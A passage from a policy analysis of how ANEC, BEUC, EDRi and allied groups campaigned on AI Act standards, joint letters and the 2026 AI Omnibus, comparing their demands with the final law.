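ANEC (2025) rejected this in its reply to the Commission's consultation on the planned omnibus. It argued that standards are voluntary and therefore "not a precondition for legal obligations", that companies are used to rules whose standards change over time, and that the risks to consumers exist now. Drawing on its experience in the committee, ANEC also said that technical complexity alone did not explain the delay. It blamed inefficient management, poor understanding of how to draft such standards, and "obfuscation" as well, but did not say who was responsible for the obfuscation.

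ANEC is right that a provider must check its data for bias whether or not a standard explains how. In 2025 it maintained that the Act's principles and obligations were clear enough for companies to act on, but in earlier work with BEUC and EDRi it had complained that key requirements were so vague that standards bodies would have to decide what they meant. The two views are compatible, since a company can start looking for bias before anyone has set an exact limit. However, the company would bear the risk that an authority or court later set a different limit from the one it had assumed.

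The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules despite ANEC's opposition, citing the delayed standards in the recitals of the AI Omnibus. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for most listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. ANEC had signed joint letters with other groups during the 2026 negotiations.

By early December 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard known to have been cited in the Official Journal. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, dataset governance and human oversight. What counts as unwanted bias is therefore still undecided, and ANEC still has a chance to influence the answer.

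### The campaign for a new law on standard-setting

ANEC and BEUC also want to change the system itself. Their Mercator-funded project on AI standards had a political side and also gave civil society groups practical advice on how to join the committees, through a national standards body, through ANEC or as observers. ANEC warned them that the work takes a lot of time and that many would have to hire a specialist.

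On the political side, the project paid for a study by a law professor at the European University Institute in Florence. In *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, Micklitz (2023) accepted from the outset that there was no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them required the AI industry's expertise. He criticised the EU for applying a system it designed for industrial products in 1985 to digital products without asking whether it fitted. It is easier to leave the details to standards when they concern the strength of a ladder than when they concern fundamental rights.

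Micklitz considered leaving things as they were, amending Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation, or amending the digital laws themselves. He drafted an amended regulation titled "Standardisation Governance Act". ANEC and BEUC had commissioned the study but did not adopt it as their position. In January 2024 they published their own recommendations under the same title, with several of the same ideas.

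They wanted the regulation to prevent harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also wanted any law that relies on standards to have precise requirements, and the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which already reviews its impact assessments, to check this before the Commission proposes the law. Such a rule would have made it hard for the Commission to propose the AI Act with an undefined duty to look for bias.

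ANEC and BEUC also wanted a new Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, with experts from a range of disciplines, to replace the outside consultants who normally assess standards for the Commission's review. They wanted free public access to harmonised standards as well.

They asked for civil society groups to be able to participate in national standards bodies for free and receive more public funding, and for organisations such as ANEC to have the right to chair technical committees. They also asked for the Commission to be able to name further groups in a request and give them direct access to the work. The summary of their proposals does not include a vote for ANEC, although the lack of one is the most obvious limit on its power.

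Some of this has happened without a new regulation. Six weeks after the call, the Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards, but in a case brought by two other organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. For the AI standards, the Commission has replaced the outside consultants with its own staff. This partly resembles the proposed scrutiny board, but the Commission gave its in-house expertise as the reason and did not mention ANEC or BEUC.

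In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group. The main aim is to produce standards faster. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time from six years to four. EN 18286 was already within that target, taking less than three and a half years from the first request to citation, but the original deadline for the AI standards had allowed less than two.

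The proposal would also set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, make it easier for small firms to take part, and let other standards organisations contribute. These plans overlap only slightly with what ANEC and BEUC asked for in 2024, and it is unclear whether the Commission took any of them from the two groups. Letting other organisations contribute could weaken ANEC's position, because its right to a seat applies to CEN and CENELEC committees and it would need similar rights elsewhere.

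ANEC's demands for the revision are more modest than the 2024 title suggests. It wants "focused amendments" rather than an overhaul, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. It still asks for clearer requests, a permanent assessment body with experts from several disciplines, and for final responsibility to rest with the Commission. It also warns that faster procedures must not make the process less inclusive or transparent.

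Even the small firms that the Commission wants to help are not fully satisfied. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which Small Business Standards published in December with two business associations, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the text, so ANEC and BEUC can still press for the parts of their 2024 programme that the Commission left out.

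## Joint letters with EDRi, Access Now and other groups

BEUC works with digital rights groups mostly through joint letters, but it does not sign all of them. The table shows who took part in eight letters on AI, based on the published names of drafters and signatories. EDRi and Access Now share a column because they took part in the same letters.

| Date | Subject | BEUC | ANEC | EDRi and Access Now |
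|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Fundamental rights in the AI Act | No | Drafted | Drafted |
| July 2023 | Fundamental rights in the trilogue | No | No | Drafted |
| September 2023 | Exemption from high-risk status | Led | No | Led |
| April 2025 | Compensation for harm caused by AI | Signed | No | No |
| July 2025 | No delay or reopening of the AI Act | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| 8 April 2026 | Products the AI Act covers | Signed | Signed | Signed |
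| 15 April 2026 | Rejection of the AI Omnibus | No | No | Signed |
| 5 May 2026 | Products the AI Act covers | Signed | Signed | No |

### The exemption that brought BEUC in

BEUC was not part of the first large coalition on the AI Act. In November 2021 ANEC, EDRi, Access Now and seven other organisations drafted a statement with nine demands, which had 115 supporters. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) reproduces it in full. The supporters wanted to ban facial recognition in public spaces, whoever used it, as well as emotion recognition and crime prediction software. Two of their demands were closer to consumer policy. They wanted healthcare and insurance on the list of high-risk areas, and they already made ANEC's point that lawmakers, not standards bodies, should decide questions such as bias.

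EDRi, Access Now and eleven others drafted a new statement for the trilogue in July 2023. Neither BEUC nor ANEC is among the roughly 150 signatories listed in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023). Much of the statement concerned police, border and security agencies, which may be why BEUC did not sign, though it gave no public reason. The groups also wanted negotiators to delete a new exemption from the high-risk rules, and BEUC joined them in this demand two months later.

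In 2021, the Commission proposed classifying as high-risk every AI system with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing job applicants. The Council and the Parliament each added an exemption, which Access Now's *Joint statement* describes in a footnote. The Council's text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's text exempted systems that posed no significant risk, but the developer had to notify a national authority, which then had three months to respond.

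Some exemption was sensible. Software that only finds duplicate job applications serves a purpose the law lists as high-risk, but it does not judge anyone, so the full duties would be excessive. The groups objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They expected unscrupulous developers to gain an advantage over careful ones, and authorities to lack the staff to check.

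BEUC, EDRi and Access Now share the byline of EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) and are its first signatories. Another 115 organisations signed, according to BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). They included vzbv, the Norwegian Consumer Council, the Spanish group OCU and Greece's KEPKA, so BEUC brought part of its network into a coalition that had been mainly rights groups.

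They did not get what they wanted. The AI Act kept the exemption, and without the three-month review in the Parliament's version. A provider only has to write down its assessment and register the system in a public EU database before putting it on the market. In BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), BEUC called registration the only transparency mechanism attached to the exemption. (The paper dates the joint letter to October 2023, but it came out on 7 September.)

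### Two letters in 2025

In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI liability directive. The proposal would have made claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

In April, BEUC protested against the planned withdrawal of the liability proposal with ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025) explains that people harmed by an AI system often know that something went wrong but not which company in the supply chain caused it, and that their chances of compensation depend on the country they live in. The groups asked for new rules under which claimants would not have to prove fault, which was more than the proposal had offered. The Commission withdrew the proposal anyway, and the AI Omnibus contains no liability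 rules.

The letter of 9 July 2025 had much broader support, with more than 40 organisations and nine individuals signing it. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the signatories asked the Commission to enforce the Act instead of changing it. Companies were citing the missing standards as a reason for delay, and the signatories replied that the standards were late mainly because of industry. They complained that the Commission had not set up the Advisory Forum, through which civil society is supposed to advise on the Act. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus four months later.

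### What the letters asked for and what the AI Omnibus contains

The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules and stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted from those rules. In March 2026 the Parliament went further and voted to move all the product laws out of Annex I, Section A, including those on toys, medical devices and machinery.

BEUC organised its reply with a wider group than usual. The 32 organisations behind its *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) included associations of European doctors and hospitals, as well as the TIC Council and TÜV-Verband, which represent companies that test and certify products. The organisations argued that laws on medical devices do not explicitly address the risks of AI, and that the EU's new toy safety regulation relies on the AI Act to do so. Moving the products would also complicate the law, because the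 EU would have to write AI requirements into about twelve separate acts.

On 5 May, two days before the deal, BEUC and ANEC wrote again with CDT Europe and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group. BEUC's second *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) urged negotiators to reject any change to the scope of Annex I, "however limited".

The final column of the table follows the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the new law.

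| Issue | Demand in the letters | Starting positions | AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and toys | Keep in Section A | Parliament: move out | Kept in Section A |
| Machinery | Keep in Section A | Parliament: move out | Moved to Section B |
| Registration of self-exempted systems | Keep in full (EDRi's letter; BEUC in its own papers) | Commission: delete; Parliament and Council: reduce | Reduced |
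| Start of high-risk duties | No delay | All three: delay | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| "Nudification" systems | None | Parliament: ban | Ban applies from 2 December 2026 |

#### Medical devices, toys and machinery

The joint letters most plausibly succeeded on medical devices. Industry had wanted these out, and doctors and hospitals could tell lawmakers with some authority what removing them might mean for patients. But the Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, gave a simpler explanation, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. She said the Parliament had wanted to move twelve laws and the Council accepted only the one on machinery.

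The Council had adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, almost four weeks before BEUC's letter. The Parliament also had little time to hold out, since without a deal the original high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August. Caroli (2026), who had signed the April letter in a personal capacity, mentions this deadline and the exceptionally tight schedule in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The letter may have helped governments stand firm, but there is no public evidence that it changed any institution's position.

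The same coalition made the same general argument but lost on machinery. Moving machinery was a key demand of Germany, whose chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised company heads in April that he would try to exempt industrial AI. Kokalari denied that the move was a concession to Germany alone and said that many European companies had complained. BEUC's case was also weaker on machinery, because its two letters described in detail what could happen to patients and children but did not mention machinery by name.

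The testing companies that signed the April letter earn money from checks that the law makes compulsory, so they had a commercial reason to keep products under the AI Act. That does not make their argument wrong, but it makes their signatures less valuable as independent expert opinion. They may have hoped for more than they got, because the European Parliament and Council confirmed that manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI may still follow harmonised standards instead of hiring an outside body where the relevant product law allows it.

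Medical devices and toys have not kept all their protection either. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already offers equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties under the AI Act. BEUC fears the Commission will use this power to deregulate further. But in the letter of 5 May, BEUC and its partners argued that product laws offer no equivalent protection. If they are right, the Commission should find very little to limit. The Parliament or the Council can also block a decision if it thinks the decision limits the duties too much.

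The AI Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", the category that makes AI inside a product high-risk. A function that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. BEUC had asked negotiators not to change the classification rules.

For machinery, the Commission must write matching health and safety requirements into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start for other products. Whether BEUC's warning about dangerous machines comes true therefore depends on whether the Commission does this properly and on time. EDRi's objection would remain even if it did. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) pointed out that AI in machines can also monitor workers and set the pace of their work, which physical safety rules were not designed to address.

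#### Registration and the new dates

BEUC told the Commission in February that registering an exempt system adds very little burden, since the provider has to document its reasons anyway. Without a register, nobody outside the authorities could see how often companies used the exemption or in which sectors.

Companies still have to register, but no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. The public can find out which companies use the exemption but will struggle to judge whether a system qualifies for it. Authorities can request the full assessment.

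The Parliament and the Council had both restored a reduced duty in March, before the April letters. BEUC's February paper may have contributed, but others may have too. The EU's data protection authorities had issued an opinion on the AI Omnibus in January, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) finds that the Council's position reflects some of the authorities' concerns.

BEUC's *AI Omnibus*, a two-page paper for the trilogue, opposed any delay to the rules for high-risk systems but asked for unconditional dates if there had to be one. The rules were still delayed, though the new dates are fixed. Even after those dates, a company can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the rules if it sold at least one unit of the same model beforehand and does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

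#### The ban on "nudification"

None of the eight letters asked for this ban. BEUC and Agence Europe both link the ban to the Grok scandal, in which people used the AI tool on X to make sexualised images of women and children, thousands of them according to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026).

BEUC supported the aim but warned in April that a badly written ban could make open-source general-purpose models illegal. The final version covers systems made to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. If people bypass the safeguards, the developer's obligations depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. This partly addresses BEUC's concern, but it is not clear whether BEUC influenced the wording.

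### The case for the changes

The companies that wanted these changes mainly objected to following two sets of rules. A medical device manufacturer already has to assess risks and document its product under the medical device regulation. The AI Act requires similar work for the AI inside the device, and the manufacturer may have to deal with a second authority. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the technology association DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a "missed opportunity" for this reason. It pointed out that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are startups or small and medium-sized firms, which would feel the extra cost most.

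Another industry group, the CCIA, supported the delay but considered it the "bare minimum". Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that compliance had become more expensive than expected because standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

BEUC and its partners replied that there was nothing to streamline, because product laws hardly deal with AI. That overstates the case, since two assessments can cover different risks and still mean more forms, tests and inspections for the same small company. But the AI Act already lets companies combine much of this work in their existing procedures, so taking products out of the Act was not the only solution.

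The European Parliament and Council did not really settle the argument. In one recital of the AI Omnibus, they say the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", but a few pages later they justify the machinery exception by citing the risk of "overlaps".

### Where BEUC and EDRi parted

EDRi and Access Now signed BEUC's letter of 8 April. A week later they went further in an open letter from 41 organisations, which called on the EU institutions to reject the AI Omnibus altogether. The groups objected to its content and also to the procedure, because the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment.

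BEUC had made the same criticism but wanted a better text. In February it had welcomed parts of the proposal, such as stronger supervisory powers for the AI Office, provided the office got enough staff. When the Parliament adopted its position, BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) criticised the plan for Annex I but praised the return of registration.

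EDRi and BEUC largely agreed on what was wrong with the AI omnibus deal, but not on whether it was worth having. EDRi urged the Parliament to vote it down, though it acknowledged that negotiators had stopped one of the Commission's worst ideas, the end of registration. BEUC regretted the deal, but its *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) called the decision on medical devices and toys "good news" and noted that negotiators had blocked the most harmful changes.

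Part of the reason is that BEUC and EDRi care about different things. BEUC could point to products that consumers buy. EDRi was more concerned with the precedent, because companies could now treat the time before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. EDRi was also less impressed by the "nudification" ban, because emotion recognition used on migrants remained legal and it did not want a headline ban to distract from the wider rollback.

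Rejecting the deal would also have forced many companies to meet the high-risk duties from August without any cited standard to follow. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus on data

BEUC and EDRi are closer on the Digital Omnibus on data, which would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules. BEUC mainly worries that companies could rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. Meta won with this argument in Cologne. That ruling was provisional, but consumer groups would find the argument much harder to beat if the EU wrote it into law.

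BEUC also expects that people will find it harder to learn how companies use their data and to challenge violations. Both BEUC and EDRi worry about sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The AI Omnibus already allows more companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. EDRi fears that the data proposal will add further exceptions until such processing becomes normal, and BEUC has asked lawmakers for stronger safeguards.

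So far they have mostly made these points separately. In the July 2025 letter they warned against reopening the GDPR, but none of the eight letters contains a joint position on training AI without consent. The data proposal was still before the Parliament and the Council when the AI Omnibus passed.
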